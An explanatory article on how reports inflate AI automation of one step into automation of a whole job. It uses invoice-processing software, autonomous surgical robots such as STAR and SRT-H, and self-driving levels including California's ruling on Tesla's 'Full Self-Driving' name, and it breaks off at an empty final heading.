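# Claims that AI has automated a job when it has automated one step

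## What is the difference between automating a step and automating a job?

Automation means having a machine or a program do work that a person would otherwise do. Reports of automation by artificial intelligence (AI) often describe a system as if it did a whole job when it did only one part, under conditions its makers chose or with people helping. For example, software that copies figures from invoices may be described, after a few retellings, as software that replaces the accounts department. Employers use such reports to plan their hiring, and safety researchers use them to judge how close AI is to having a dangerous ability. Readers who have recognized several inflated reports may also dismiss a system that really does the whole job.

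### The clerk and the invoice

An accounts clerk handles a company's bills. A supplier delivers forty office chairs and sends an invoice. The clerk reads the supplier's name, the date and the amount, compares them with the order and the delivery record, gets approval, pays, and enters the payment in the ledger. On other days the clerk phones a supplier whose invoice never came, argues about six broken chairs, notices that an email asking for a change of bank details is fraudulent, and explains to an auditor why the company paid one bill twice.

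Reading the invoice is a *step*, because it is only part of a task and does not by itself deliver the result someone wanted. The company wanted to pay the right supplier the right amount, and a perfect transcript of the invoice does not do that. Settling the invoice, from its arrival to the ledger entry, is a *task*, a piece of work with its own result. The *job* is all the tasks and responsibilities the company employs the clerk to carry out, including answering for mistakes. Whether a piece of work is a step or a task depends on the result someone wants. For a historian who needs a table of prices from old invoices, reading them is the entire task.

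Software designers divide up the work in much the same way. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026), which describes a business software system, divides the work of paying suppliers into eight functions, none of which is taking responsibility for a payment that went wrong. One function, "invoice capture", extracts information from a PDF or an image. Others validate the invoice against orders and contracts, look for duplicates, make the payment, and reconcile the supplier's statements with the company's records.

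Work is *scripted* when people set the order of actions, the starting state and the test of success in advance. A system works *end-to-end* when it gets from the original request to an accepted result without a person doing or fixing any step.

A system can work from start to finish in a largely scripted setting, and many tests of AI agents (programs that carry out a series of actions with software tools) have this form. In one task from *AGIBenchmark* (2026), an agent must match six supplier invoices, line by line, against purchase orders and delivery records, list every discrepancy, and post only the invoices that match completely. The task fixes the records, the test of success and even the surprises, but leaves the order of work open. When the agent first opens a certain delivery record, a correction for rejected goods arrives, and an invoice that had matched no longer does. The first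 posting returns only the word "submitted", so the agent has to check the ledger to learn whether it went through. An agent that passes has done much more than read documents, but somebody had prepared the orders and delivery records for its six invoices, and it did not have to talk to a supplier.

### The four parts of an automation claim

Every claim to have automated something has four parts, whether or not the writer states them: the steps covered, the operating conditions, the level of human intervention and the acceptance standard. The operating conditions are the places, inputs and circumstances in which the system got its result. Human intervention includes any help, correction, approval or takeover by a person while the system works. The acceptance standard is what counts as success.

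*MADP* (Gosmar and Zenezini, 2026) describes an invoice system in commercial use. Gosmar heads AI at Tesisquare, the company whose engineers worked on the system. Five programs run in sequence to sort documents by supplier, split batches into single documents, convert pages into structured text, extract the required fields with a language model, and check the result, for instance by testing whether subtotal plus tax equals the total. The checks use the document itself and do not compare it with an order or a delivery. A person looks at any document that fails a check or gets a low confidence score.

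The headline figure, a "full-pipeline automation rate" of 97.0%, means that 926 of 955 documents went through the five programs. Of the rest, 9 went to an older text-recognition system and 20 to a manual web portal. The rate measures which route documents took, not how many the software got right or finished alone. Gosmar and Zenezini report a human review rate of 15%, yet describe the 926 documents as handled "end-to-end". They also compare the 97% favourably with the 85–95% *accuracy* typical of older systems, although accuracy is the share of documents read correctly.

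Accuracy comes from a separate test on 100 documents, where success meant getting every required field right. A language model working directly on the PDFs managed 60%. The full set of programs without human corrections reached 92.5%, and with human corrections 98.5%. A writer can enlarge every part of that result without anyone running a new test:

| Part of the claim | Wording that fits the test | Wider wording | What the wider wording adds |
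|---|---|---|---|
| Steps covered | The software sorts documents, extracts fields and checks sums | "AI processes invoices" | Matching, approval, payment, disputes |
| Operating conditions | Five documents from each of 20 categories already in use | "AI reads any invoice" | New suppliers, for whom error rates run higher |
| Human intervention | 98.5% accuracy with people correcting errors | "AI is 98.5% accurate" | Credit for corrections that people made |
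| Acceptance standard | Every required field is right | "AI gets invoices right" | That the bill was genuine and the company owed the money |

With all four widened at once, the sentence becomes "AI can do an accounts clerk's work".

In the same paper, Gosmar and Zenezini project that a company with 100,000 invoices a year could go from 23 full-time staff to 7, a cut of about 70%. Nobody observed this cut. By their own timing, a person needs about 120 seconds to process an invoice by hand, so 100,000 invoices take some 3,300 hours, or roughly a year's work for two people, but the projection assigns 20 of the 23 staff to data entry and validation. Gosmar and Zenezini explain that the staffing numbers include overhead beyond handling documents directly, so most of the projected saving must come from that overhead. Software that reads invoices does not remove any part of it that consists of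 phone calls and disputes over damaged goods.

*The Last Human Gate* (Canale, 2026) separates four claims about automating the series of reviews (legal, security, cost and so on) that a large company runs before it buys or connects new software. The claims are that software can carry out one specified review, that it can get a project through every review in the series, that accepted work then takes fewer human hours in total, and that the organisation needs fewer people for the same output and quality. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the next. On 300 invented projects, the best of three language models passed 95% of single reviews and completed 77% of whole series, but neither figure measures hours saved. The models also received each project's file ready-made, and Canale points out that obtaining the file is separate work.

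A success rate also doesn't measure the share of labour removed. Suppose software settles 80% of invoices and passes the other 20% to the clerk. If those are harder invoices that already took twice the average time, they accounted for 40% of the clerk's hours before the software arrived. If the clerk now needs 50% longer for each, to work out what the software did, 60% of the original hours remain. Canale offers this arithmetic only as an illustration, but it shows that automating 80% of invoices need not save 80% of the work.

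Reports on surgical robots, self-driving cars and coding programs, the cases that come next, invite the same four kinds of widening.

### The first-step fallacy

The criticism is about as old as AI research. In the 1950s researchers built mechanical dictionaries, programs that translated text word by word, and many of them concluded that a working translator was close. Government agencies spent about 16 million dollars on machine translation over ten years. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had studied the field closely, thought the early success misleading. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, quoted his diagnosis that researchers had solved many problems quickly, but these were the simplest ones, and the "few" that remained were very hard.

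The computer scientists Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman defined progress in AI as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus replied that by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward a flight to the moon.

In a talk quoted in Dreyfus's *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Bar-Hillel later described the error in general terms. He said that people who get a computer to do something for the first time tend to believe that the rest is a matter of technical skill. But the step from not doing a thing to doing it a little, he said, is much smaller than the step from there to doing it well. Dreyfus found this too generous because it assumes that the approach will reach the goal and corrects only the estimate of the distance. He argued that calling a result a first step requires some reason to believe that more steps of the same sort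 would eventually reach the goal. Otherwise, the result may lead away from it.

Both versions apply to the clerk. Bar-Hillel's is about the work left within a step, since software that reads nine invoices in ten still can't read the smudged and handwritten ones. Dreyfus's is about the gap between the step and the job. Even if the software reads more and more invoices correctly, it may get no closer to settling a dispute with a supplier.

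Dreyfus returned to the subject in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), where he described the fallacy as the belief that researchers have been "inching along a continuum" with AI at its end, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes this definition and starts her own critique from it in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). Her examples are the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson, and GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. People had described each of them as a step, or a first step, toward something much larger.

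The words people use to describe software make the mistake easier. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained of "wishful mnemonics", the habit of giving part of a program a name like UNDERSTAND and then believing that it understands. Mitchell's example, in a talk recorded in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), is a program that extracts information from texts. It seems natural to say that the program is "reading", and then to suppose that it does what a human reader does. "Software that reads invoices" is another example. A clerk who reads an invoice for forty chairs may remember that the office has only twelve desks, while the software returns a name, a date and an amount.

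### What the critics got wrong

Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Seymour Papert, then at MIT, replied in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968) that a machine had beaten Dreyfus at chess while the paper was in press. He also made a more lasting objection to the reasoning. Dreyfus had treated the failure of one program as a limit on all programs, and had asked whether computers could play chess when the useful questions were how well and on how large a machine. Optimists misjudged chess too. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years, but it took until 1997. Still, the early chess programs were a real first step, since Deep Blue won largely by searching enormous numbers of positions, the approach whose limits Dreyfus had stressed.

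In 1965 translation was Dreyfus's clearest case of failure, but by 2021 Mitchell could list translation between hundreds of languages among the things that had proved relatively easy for machines. The systems that succeeded were neural networks trained on large collections of text, and they owed little to the mechanical dictionary. Dreyfus was right to doubt that the mechanical dictionary would lead to good translation, but it was a mistake to infer from this that machines would never translate well.

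*Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"*, a 2021 blog post, raised a similar objection to Mitchell's treatment of GPT-3. The reviewer accepted that the first-step fallacy is real but argued that narrow results carry over more than Mitchell allowed. DeepMind, for example, moved quickly from AlphaGo, which played the board game Go, to MuZero, which also learned video games. The reviewer added that GPT-3 was already somewhat general and belonged in a different class from a chess program.

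Progress since 2021 has strongly favoured the reviewer on this point. The models in Canale's test include GPT-5.6 Luna, a descendant of GPT-3, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which passed 95% of single reviews. Both are general-purpose language models, a kind of system that Mitchell doubted was a step towards general AI at all. Papert's remark about the size of the machine also looks better now, because much of the gain came from training similar models with far more computing power. Some of Mitchell's other judgements have become dated too. In 2021 it was fair to list self-driving cars among the broken promises, but cars now make whole trips without a driver.

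Automating a single step can be worthwhile in itself. Dreyfus argued for this in 1965, recommending mechanical dictionaries as an aid to translators and suggesting that a chess player with a machine to count out the variations would be a formidable opponent. In the Tesisquare system, a person needs about 45 seconds to check a flagged invoice, compared with 120 seconds to process one by hand. That saving is useful even if the clerk's other duties stay the same.

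In 1972 Dreyfus demanded a reason to think that more of the same would reach the goal. That demand is still a useful test of which results are promising. GPT-3 met it to some degree, because it could attempt new kinds of task from a few examples in its instructions, without further training. An invoice reader that improves from 92.5% to 99% on the same fields does not meet it. A general agent that passed the matching task in *AGIBenchmark*, including the late correction, would come closer, because it would have checked the invoices against other records and handled a change partway through.

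## What have surgical robots done without a surgeon's hands?

According to Science Friday's radio interview *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025), almost a quarter of operations in the United States use a robot, and a surgeon controls every movement it makes. With the da Vinci system, the best known of these robots, the surgeon sits at a console and steers small instruments inserted through keyhole cuts. Engineers call this direct control from a distance *teleoperation*. In a handful of experiments over the past decade, a program has moved the instruments instead. Most covered one part of an operation, on a live animal or on organs from a dead one, but some news outlets described the result as a whole operation.

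### A robot that stitched a bowel

In January 2022, a team at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore reported that its Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot, or STAR, had stitched the bowel of a live pig through keyhole cuts. The procedure, called an anastomosis, joins two open ends of intestine into one tube. People first marked the tissue with near-infrared tags that the robot's camera could follow. Software then worked out where each stitch should go, a person approved the plan, and the robot carried it out, moving from one stage to the next by rules that engineers had written by hand. People also supervised the operation, according to ASME's *Robot Performs Laparoscopic Surgery*.

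*The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*, a review from August 2026, reports that across four pigs the STAR robot placed its needle and spaced its stitches more consistently than expert surgeons did. STAR placed 83% of the stitches on its own, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Past, Present and Future of Robotic Surgery*. A person stepped in for the other 17%, mostly because the robot had trouble finding the right angle at certain corners. Justin Opfermann, one of STAR's engineers, told the magazine that later trials, unpublished at the time, had reached the high 90s.

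Those percentages are shares of the stitches. Before joining a bowel, a surgeon often has to decide how much diseased tissue to remove and cut it out, and afterward has to check that the join does not leak. In IEEE Spectrum's *Autonomous Robot Surgeon Bests Humans in World First*, Blake Hannaford, a pioneer of autonomous surgical robotics at the University of Washington, pointed out that people had placed the tags for an earlier version of STAR, and that surgeons often join bowel with staplers that finish in seconds. The STAR team answered that it had chosen stitching only to prove that an autonomous robot could work on soft tissue.

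### Seventeen actions on a pig's gallbladder

Axel Krieger, the engineer who led STAR, next worked on a robot that would need neither tags nor a hand-written sequence. Before removing a gallbladder, the small sac under the liver that stores bile, a surgeon has to close and cut the cystic duct, which carries the bile, and the cystic artery, which supplies the blood. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that did this clipping and cutting on organs from dead pigs. The system, whose name stands for Surgical Robot Transformer-Hierarchy, runs on a da Vinci robot.

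SRT-H divides the work between two neural networks, according to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI. Every three seconds, a planner takes in the five latest images from the camera inside the body and produces two short instructions in English. One names the next action, such as placing the second clip on the left tube, and the other proposes a correction, such as moving the right arm to the right. The planner also outputs a yes-or-no flag for whether the robot needs correcting, which determines which instruction goes to the second network, a movement model. The movement model uses that instruction, along with images from the main camera and two small cameras on the instruments, to generate roughly the next two seconds of motion.

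This arrangement is meant to help the robot recover from mistakes. On their project page for *SRT-H* (2025), the researchers write that no learned robot avoids every error, so they wanted one that could notice and repair small errors. A program trained only to copy good performances has no examples of a badly placed clip to learn from, and may have no useful response to one.

Hansen, Kim and colleagues (2026) published the robot's training data in *ImitateCholec*. The data contain more than 18,000 short demonstrations on 34 pig organs, about 20 hours in all. Two non-clinical research assistants, trained by a surgical resident, steered the robot through each action repeatedly, although many news reports said it had learned from videos of surgeons. One of the assistants worked on 31 of the 34 organs. To reuse an organ, they fitted clips that did not lock and stopped the scissors before they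 closed, making the real cut only on the last repetition. In about 5,000 demonstrations, they started with the instruments in the wrong place and showed how to correct the position.

Hansen and colleagues divide the clipping and cutting into 17 actions and call each one a "task", though none achieves a result that a patient would want. The robot grasps the neck of the gallbladder once, places three clips on each tube and cuts each tube between its clips. The other eight actions return the instrument to a starting position after each clip or cut, so that someone can load a new clip or change the tool.

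Kim and colleagues then tried SRT-H on eight gallbladders it had not encountered in training. It completed all 17 actions on each one, and nobody corrected its movements or took over. Eight successes is a small sample, since a robot that failed on one organ in ten would still get through eight in a row about 43% of the time. SRT-H did make mistakes. Videos on the project page show the clip applier closing in on both tubes at once, and overshooting its target, before the planner's correction brings it back. According to the DeepLearning.AI summary, the planner chose the right next action 97% of the time and correctly judged whether a correction was needed 95% of the time. It picked the right correction, out of 18 possible kinds, only 70% of the time, but it issues a new instruction every three seconds, so a poor correction doesn't necessarily ruin the action.

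The team also compared the robot with one expert surgeon. SRT-H moved its instruments less, and more smoothly, but took about 41% longer. Krieger told Science Friday that the team ran the robot slowly so that someone could intervene, and that the comparison was small. For this test the researchers altered the instruments to make the same motions without clipping or cutting, so that the surgeon and the robot could work on the same tissue. The result measures how each moved, and has little bearing on whose patient would have done better. New Atlas nevertheless reported that the robot's precision and skill matched those of experienced surgeons.

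### What the robot left to people

Krieger said in the same interview that gallbladder surgery has about three large parts: separating the gallbladder from the liver, clipping and cutting the duct and artery, and taking the gallbladder out. The study focused on the clipping and cutting, and none of the 17 actions detaches the gallbladder from the liver.

Much of the difficulty in clipping is working out which tube is which, and people did this before the robot started. Hansen and colleagues prepared the training organs by clearing away the surrounding tissue with forceps until the duct and artery were plainly visible. The robot's 17 actions don't include this dissection, so someone else has to expose the tubes first. A motionless third arm held each training organ upright, a rack kept it from tearing, and a clamp stopped bile from leaking. The team discarded about 10% of the organs because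 of abnormal anatomy, for example an artery that crossed the duct.

People also helped during the eight tests. The robot paused while someone loaded each new clip or swapped the clip applier for the scissors, which is normally a nurse's work. Kim and colleagues' phrase "without human intervention" is accurate for the robot's movements, but not for the whole procedure if intervention includes any help from a person.

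Daniel Herron, chief of bariatric surgery for the Mount Sinai Health System in New York, was not involved in the study. He told the medical news site Medscape, in an article reposted on the blog Awesome Capital as *How a Robot Performed Surgery Without Human Assistance* (2025), that the result was an early step and "a whole heck of a lot different from performing a full cholecystectomy", the medical name for removing a gallbladder. He pointed out that organs on a bench do not bleed or move with a heartbeat and breathing. In a patient, blood can obscure the tubes, as can smoke from the instruments that seal vessels with heat. He added that gallbladder operations vary so much that surgeons like to say they were both the easiest and the hardest cases they ever did.

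Herron's last remark is relevant to the discarded organs, since a patient with an artery in the wrong place still needs the operation. The researchers did test one complication by squirting red dye over the tissue to imitate blood, and SRT-H coped although none of its training images looked like that. The dye changed the colour of the scene, but it didn't test whether the robot could find a torn vessel while blood kept flowing from it.

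### From "step-level autonomy" to "a full operation"

Kim and colleagues ended their abstract by saying, fairly, that the work "demonstrates step-level autonomy in a surgical procedure". But the broader claims began with the researchers themselves and Johns Hopkins. On the project page, the researchers captioned one video as a gallbladder removal performed on a pig gallbladder. Johns Hopkins headed its press release "Robot performs first realistic surgery without human help". In the text beneath, it correctly referred to "a lengthy phase" of the operation, but also to a "lifelike patient", which in the experiment was a liver with its gallbladder attached.

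The claim became still broader in interviews and news coverage. Krieger compared the system to a self-driving vehicle that can "navigate any road, in any condition", according to Medical Brief's *AI surgical robot performs gallbladder op autonomously*, which cites Reuters. A member of the Johns Hopkins team told the Guardian that they had done "really a full procedure". ZME Science used that quotation under a headline announcing a "full operation" with "zero help from humans". Electronics360 announced the first fully autonomous gallbladder surgery. New Atlas reported that the robot removed organs with a 100% success rate, and Courthouse News reported that it removed eight gallbladders.

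The New York Post overstated the result as much as any of them, in a story that the same blog, Awesome Capital, copied as *AI-trained robot completes groundbreaking gall bladder operation with 100% success* (2025). The story credited the robot with separating the gallbladder from the liver, which the study left out. It later mentions that a person had to change an instrument, so the operation was not entirely automated. ZME Science also wrote of a "full phase" in its text. Readers had to read the whole article, not just the headline, to work out roughly what happened. Every retelling kept the 100% figure, but what it was said to measure grew from 17 actions to an operation.

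In a 2014 paper in the medical journal BMJ, Petroc Sumner and colleagues at Cardiff University measured how often press releases and news stories exaggerate health research. They compared 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 with the scientific papers behind them and the 668 news stories that followed. They looked for more direct advice or stronger causal claims than the paper contained, and for conclusions about people that an animal study didn't support.

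| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that contained it | News stories that contained it, when the release did | News stories that contained it, when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Claims of cause and effect | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Inference from animals to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Sumner and colleagues also found little evidence that exaggerated press releases won more coverage, so universities seem to gain nothing from them. The study is observational and did not examine claims about automation. A scientist who overstates a finding to the press officer may also overstate it to reporters, so the release may not have caused every inflated story. Still, the study's figures make it hard to blame journalists alone. The SRT-H coverage fits the pattern only in part, because the release contained the correct description and Reuters kept it,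 reporting a "phase" of the operation.

### Humanoid robots in San Diego

In July 2026, engineers and surgeons at the University of California San Diego reported in *Nature* that humanoid robots, steered by surgeons from a distance, had taken part in two operations on live pigs. UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery* describes one operation by a humanoid and a person working together. In the other, two humanoids worked side by side to remove a gallbladder, holding the long instruments used in keyhole surgery.

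The San Diego experiment was nearly the reverse of SRT-H, in which a program controlled the movements and did one portion of a removal on dead tissue. In San Diego, the robots did far more of the operation, but no program took over the surgeon's part. The experiment was new because the controls operated a general-purpose robot with two arms and legs instead of a purpose-built surgical one. One surgeon quoted in *World First* (Cockerill, 2026) hoped it would let surgeons operate remotely, and the article's headline mentions space as a place where this could help.

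Some coverage made clear that surgeons controlled the humanoid robots remotely. UC San Diego put "teleoperated" in its headline, and Shi (2026), in *US scientists use Chinese humanoid robot to carry out keyhole surgery*, mentioned the remote control in the line below the headline. Other headlines described the robots as performing the surgery, including the one on Cockerill's article, "Humanoid Robots Perform Surgery on Live Animals", and ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026). At least one editor went further and wrote that no doctors were present. A remote surgeon is not at the bedside, but the operation depends on that surgeon throughout.

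### The six levels of surgical autonomy

Surgical robots can be graded for autonomy on a scale from 0 to 5, modeled on the levels used for self-driving cars. In principle, the scale should keep people from mistaking one automated step for an automated job. The descriptions below follow *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a review from January 2026. The counts come from *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024), which graded the 49 surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared for sale between 2015 and 2023.

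| Level | Name | What the machine does | Robots cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy | Nothing on its own | Not used in the count |
| 1 | Robot assistance | Makes the surgeon's own movements steadier or finer | 42 |
| 2 | Task autonomy | Carries out particular steps under supervision | 4 |
| 3 | Conditional autonomy | Carries out a whole task, with a surgeon ready to step in | 3 |
| 4 | High autonomy | Carries out a complete procedure with little human help | 0 |
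| 5 | Full autonomy | Operates with no person involved | 0 |

86% of the cleared robots were at level 1, including the da Vinci. But *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, also from January 2026, puts most commercial systems at level 0, on the grounds that a machine that only relays a surgeon's movements has no autonomy to grade.

The disagreement is larger at the top of the scale. *Surgery 4.0*, a review from August 2026, assigns level 4 to machines that hospitals have used for years. In laser surgery for short sight, the surgeon sets the parameters and docks the laser to the eye, and the lasers then follow a programmed sequence to cut a flap in the cornea and reshape the tissue beneath it. Similarly, some orthopaedic robots mill out the cavity for an implant once the surgeon has approved a plan and matched it to the position of the patient's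 bone. In both cases the machine does the central cutting alone, with a precision that a surgeon could not easily match by hand. A surgeon still decides whether the patient should have the operation, draws up or approves the plan, and watches the machine carry it out.

These machines fall well short of level 4 by the definition in an earlier review. *Autonomous Robotic Surgery* reserves that level for a robot that interprets the patient's data, draws up its own plan and changes the plan as the operation proceeds, and it found no examples. An eye laser does none of this planning. The two reviews differ because a single number covers both who moves the instrument and who decides what it should do.

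*Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* describes a technical report from the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, that grades a machine's autonomy on four functions: generating the options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. The eye laser executes, and the surgeon does most of the rest. SRT-H also selects its next action and monitors its own errors, so it takes over more of the surgeon's judgement. Yet the laser treats living patients every day, while SRT-H has worked on eight organs from dead pigs. The grades don't record that difference, so they should be reported with which parts of the operation the machine covered and on what patients or tissue.

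### The case for going one step at a time

Krieger told Science Friday that a surgeon would always supervise the robot, and that the aim was to spare surgeons from doing every part of every operation. Surgeons have more to do each year as populations age, and Hansen and colleagues cite a forecast that the United States will be short of about 20,000 general surgeons by 2030. Patients could benefit if a robot did the clipping while a tired surgeon watched, ready to take over, even though the surgeon's job would not be automated. Ji Woong Kim, the lead author of the SRT-H paper, suggested in the Medscape article that a well-tested robot could also be better than no care in an emergency when no surgeon is available.

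Krieger thinks surgical automation might arrive as it did in cars, which had assisted braking and parking well before anyone could buy one that drove itself. The FDA has already approved a surgical camera that follows the instruments without anyone steering it. He expected automated suction and tissue holding within a few years, and automated removal of a whole gallbladder to take much longer.

Dreyfus's demand for a reason to think that more of the same will reach the goal applies here too. The case for STAR was weak, because its tags and hand-written stages suited one kind of stitching, and another operation would have needed new ones. The case for SRT-H is better, because its method is general. The same pair of networks can in principle learn another procedure from demonstrations, and Krieger said that his group was already working on the removal of tumours. But *SutureBot* (2025), from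 the same group, notes that learned systems had separately managed to lift a needle, pass it between instruments and tie a knot, while the complete suturing process remained unsolved. STAR had stitched whole bowels by then, with the help of its tags.

### Live animals and patients in late 2026

In July 2025, Krieger planned to experiment next on a living pig. The clearest result on live animals since then involves a different operation. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (September 2026) describes a program trained to remove the appendix from rabbits. A surgeon provided live demonstrations by operating on a rabbit by hand, with sensors on the instruments, rather than by steering a robot. The researchers then ran the program once on each of four live rabbits. It grasped and lifted the tissue, closed a second instrument on it and cut it with an electric current. The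 researchers believe no learned program had done this in a living animal before.

The program finished the appendectomy in three of the four rabbits. In the fourth, one of the robot's arms was in an awkward position when the program took control, and a safety mechanism halted the arm before it could touch any tissue. The three successes answer part of Herron's objection, since these animals were alive, but the program had control for only 34.2 seconds in one rabbit, 16.8 in another and 14.7 in the third. "Completed the appendectomy" is true of the cut that removes the organ, but an appendectomy also includes everything before the hand-over and after the cut.

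Another result from the same month covers a much longer period, but the system only controlled the camera and did no cutting. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* describes its use through complete soft-tissue operations in living subjects. The view was better than with a human camera assistant, and people reported a lower workload. To control the camera, the system has to recognize which phase the surgeon has reached and what the surgeon is doing.

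In people, robots still cut autonomously only in preplanned work, such as that of the eye laser and the bone mill. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* found no clinical investigations of autonomous surgical AI in human patients as of January 2026. As of August, *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* still listed STAR as the most advanced preclinical example. It expected autonomy to be delayed in the chest in particular, because the lungs move and large blood vessels are close by. Hospitals would first need, among other things, real-time fail-safes and rules for decisions that a surgeon and a machine make together.

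## How much of the driving does a self-driving car do?

In July 1995 Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem, two researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, rode from Pittsburgh to San Diego on a trip called "No Hands Across America". Their Pontiac minivan steered itself for 2,800 of the 2,850 miles. *No Hands Across America!*, from the university's Robotics Institute, notes in brackets that the researchers handled the throttle and the brake. The computer therefore steered for 98% of the distance but did a smaller share of the driving.

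The steering program, called RALPH, did one step of the driving. It kept the van in its lane by looking for the lane's centre in video of the road ahead. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015), RALPH could work from painted lines, road edges, ruts, discoloured asphalt or the position of the car in front. Civilian satellite signals were too imprecise to navigate by, so the researchers used the van's receiver only to calculate their speed. People still had to choose the route, keep a safe distance and stop at red lights.

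The researchers had to steer for the other 50 miles, which included low sun, shadows and newly paved roads without markings. A percentage of distance counts an empty mile of Kansas the same as a mile where the program can't detect the road. With nobody in the driver's seat, the van would probably have left the road the first time that happened.

Pomerleau and Jochem did not claim more than this. They made the trip to show that automated highway driving was practical and to collect data for improving RALPH, and they said at the time that fully autonomous driving was 10 to 20 years away. In 2015 Pomerleau thought it would take another five or ten years to reach the market. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, about five years after the latest date in the first estimate. In the meantime, Pomerleau and Jochem started a company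 that sold a version of RALPH that warned truck and bus drivers when they drifted out of their lane.

Later in 1995 a German team automated more of the driving over a shorter distance. *Long distance drive VaMP 1995* records that their car controlled both its steering and its speed for more than 1,600 km, and reached 180 km/h on a clear stretch of autobahn. In 2015 the parts supplier Delphi sent an Audi 3,400 miles across the United States. Durbin (2015), in *Autonomous car completes 3,400-mile US road trip*, reported that the car drove itself 99% of the time and that drivers took over only in very tricky places, such as a construction zone. That 99% covers both steering and speed, while the 98% from earlier in 1995 covers only steering.

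### The person's duties at each level

Engineers classify these systems on a scale from SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineering. Its standard J3016 defines the "dynamic driving task" as the moment-to-moment work of steering, accelerating, braking, watching the road and responding to what is there. Choosing a destination is not part of the task. The "operational design domain" is the set of conditions, such as roads, speeds and weather, in which the maker designed the system to operate.

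| Level | Name | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Gives warnings, or brakes briefly in an emergency | Drives |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and watches the road |
| 2 | Partial automation | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road the whole time and corrects mistakes |
| 3 | Conditional automation | Does all the driving within its operating conditions | Takes over when the system asks |
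| 4 | High automation | Does all the driving within its operating conditions, and gets itself to a safe stop if something fails | Nothing, and need not be in the car |
| 5 | Full automation | Does all the driving wherever a person could | Nothing |

On this scale, RALPH was a Level 1 system and the German car of 1995 was Level 2. Both levels are driver assistance because a person has to watch the road throughout. Level 3 is awkward in practice because the person may look away but has to be ready to take over. At Level 4 the passenger can sleep, as long as the trip stays within the system's operating conditions.

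A manufacturer assigns a level according to what it designed the system to do, not how well the system performs. A Level 2 system that needs correcting only once in a thousand miles is still Level 2, and somebody has to watch all thousand because nobody knows when the mistake will come. A Level 4 shuttle, by contrast, might drive only one loop of road at walking pace. The level also doesn't measure safety, which has to be measured separately.

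### California's ruling on "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

Tesla sells a Level 2 system to private owners, and for years it called the more expensive version "Full Self-Driving Capability". The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car makers and dealers, objected to that name, to "Autopilot", and to a line on Tesla's website describing a system designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge found the names misleading. The DMV adopted those findings in December (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025).

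According to Electrek, a news site about electric cars, the judge found the name "Autopilot" ambiguous rather than plainly false. But the judge held that its use followed "a long but unlawful tradition" of exploiting ambiguity, because a reasonable person could think the car did not need their constant attention. The judge found "Full Self-Driving" to be "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual", since no car with the feature could drive itself.

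In a lawsuit against the California DMV dated 13 February 2026, Tesla's lawyers wrote that it was "impossible" to buy or use the features without seeing repeated statements that they do not make the car autonomous. KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026) adds that Tesla criticised the DMV for calling no customers as witnesses and relying almost entirely on one law professor. Tesla also argued that the DMV had known about the features' names since 2014 and 2016 without objecting. In an earlier filing, covered in the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023), it claimed that free speech protected the names.

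The point about missing witnesses is fair, but some evidence of confusion came from Tesla itself. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling* reports that Tesla's polling expert found roughly a third of buyers at least partly confused by the names. Electrek is openly hostile to Tesla on this subject, though a poll Tesla commissioned for its defence is unlikely to exaggerate the problem. The warnings may well have been accurate and prominent, but the name they were attached to contradicted them, much as the Johns Hopkins headline about a surgical robot contradicted the accurate phrase "a lengthy phase" beneath it.

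The judge had proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to avoid the sales suspension. On 17 February 2026 the DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. Tesla had already renamed the other product at issue "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", so the DMV did not suspend its sales licence. Tesla is still asking the court to overturn the finding that it advertised falsely.

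The word "Supervised", which Tesla added to the name Full Self-Driving, makes clear that a person may still have to intervene, and drivers need to know that. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, opened an investigation into 2.88 million Teslas after linking the system to 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, according to Electrek. NHTSA is investigating cars that ran red lights or drove into oncoming lanes, mistakes that an attentive driver is supposed to correct.

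### Whole trips without a driver

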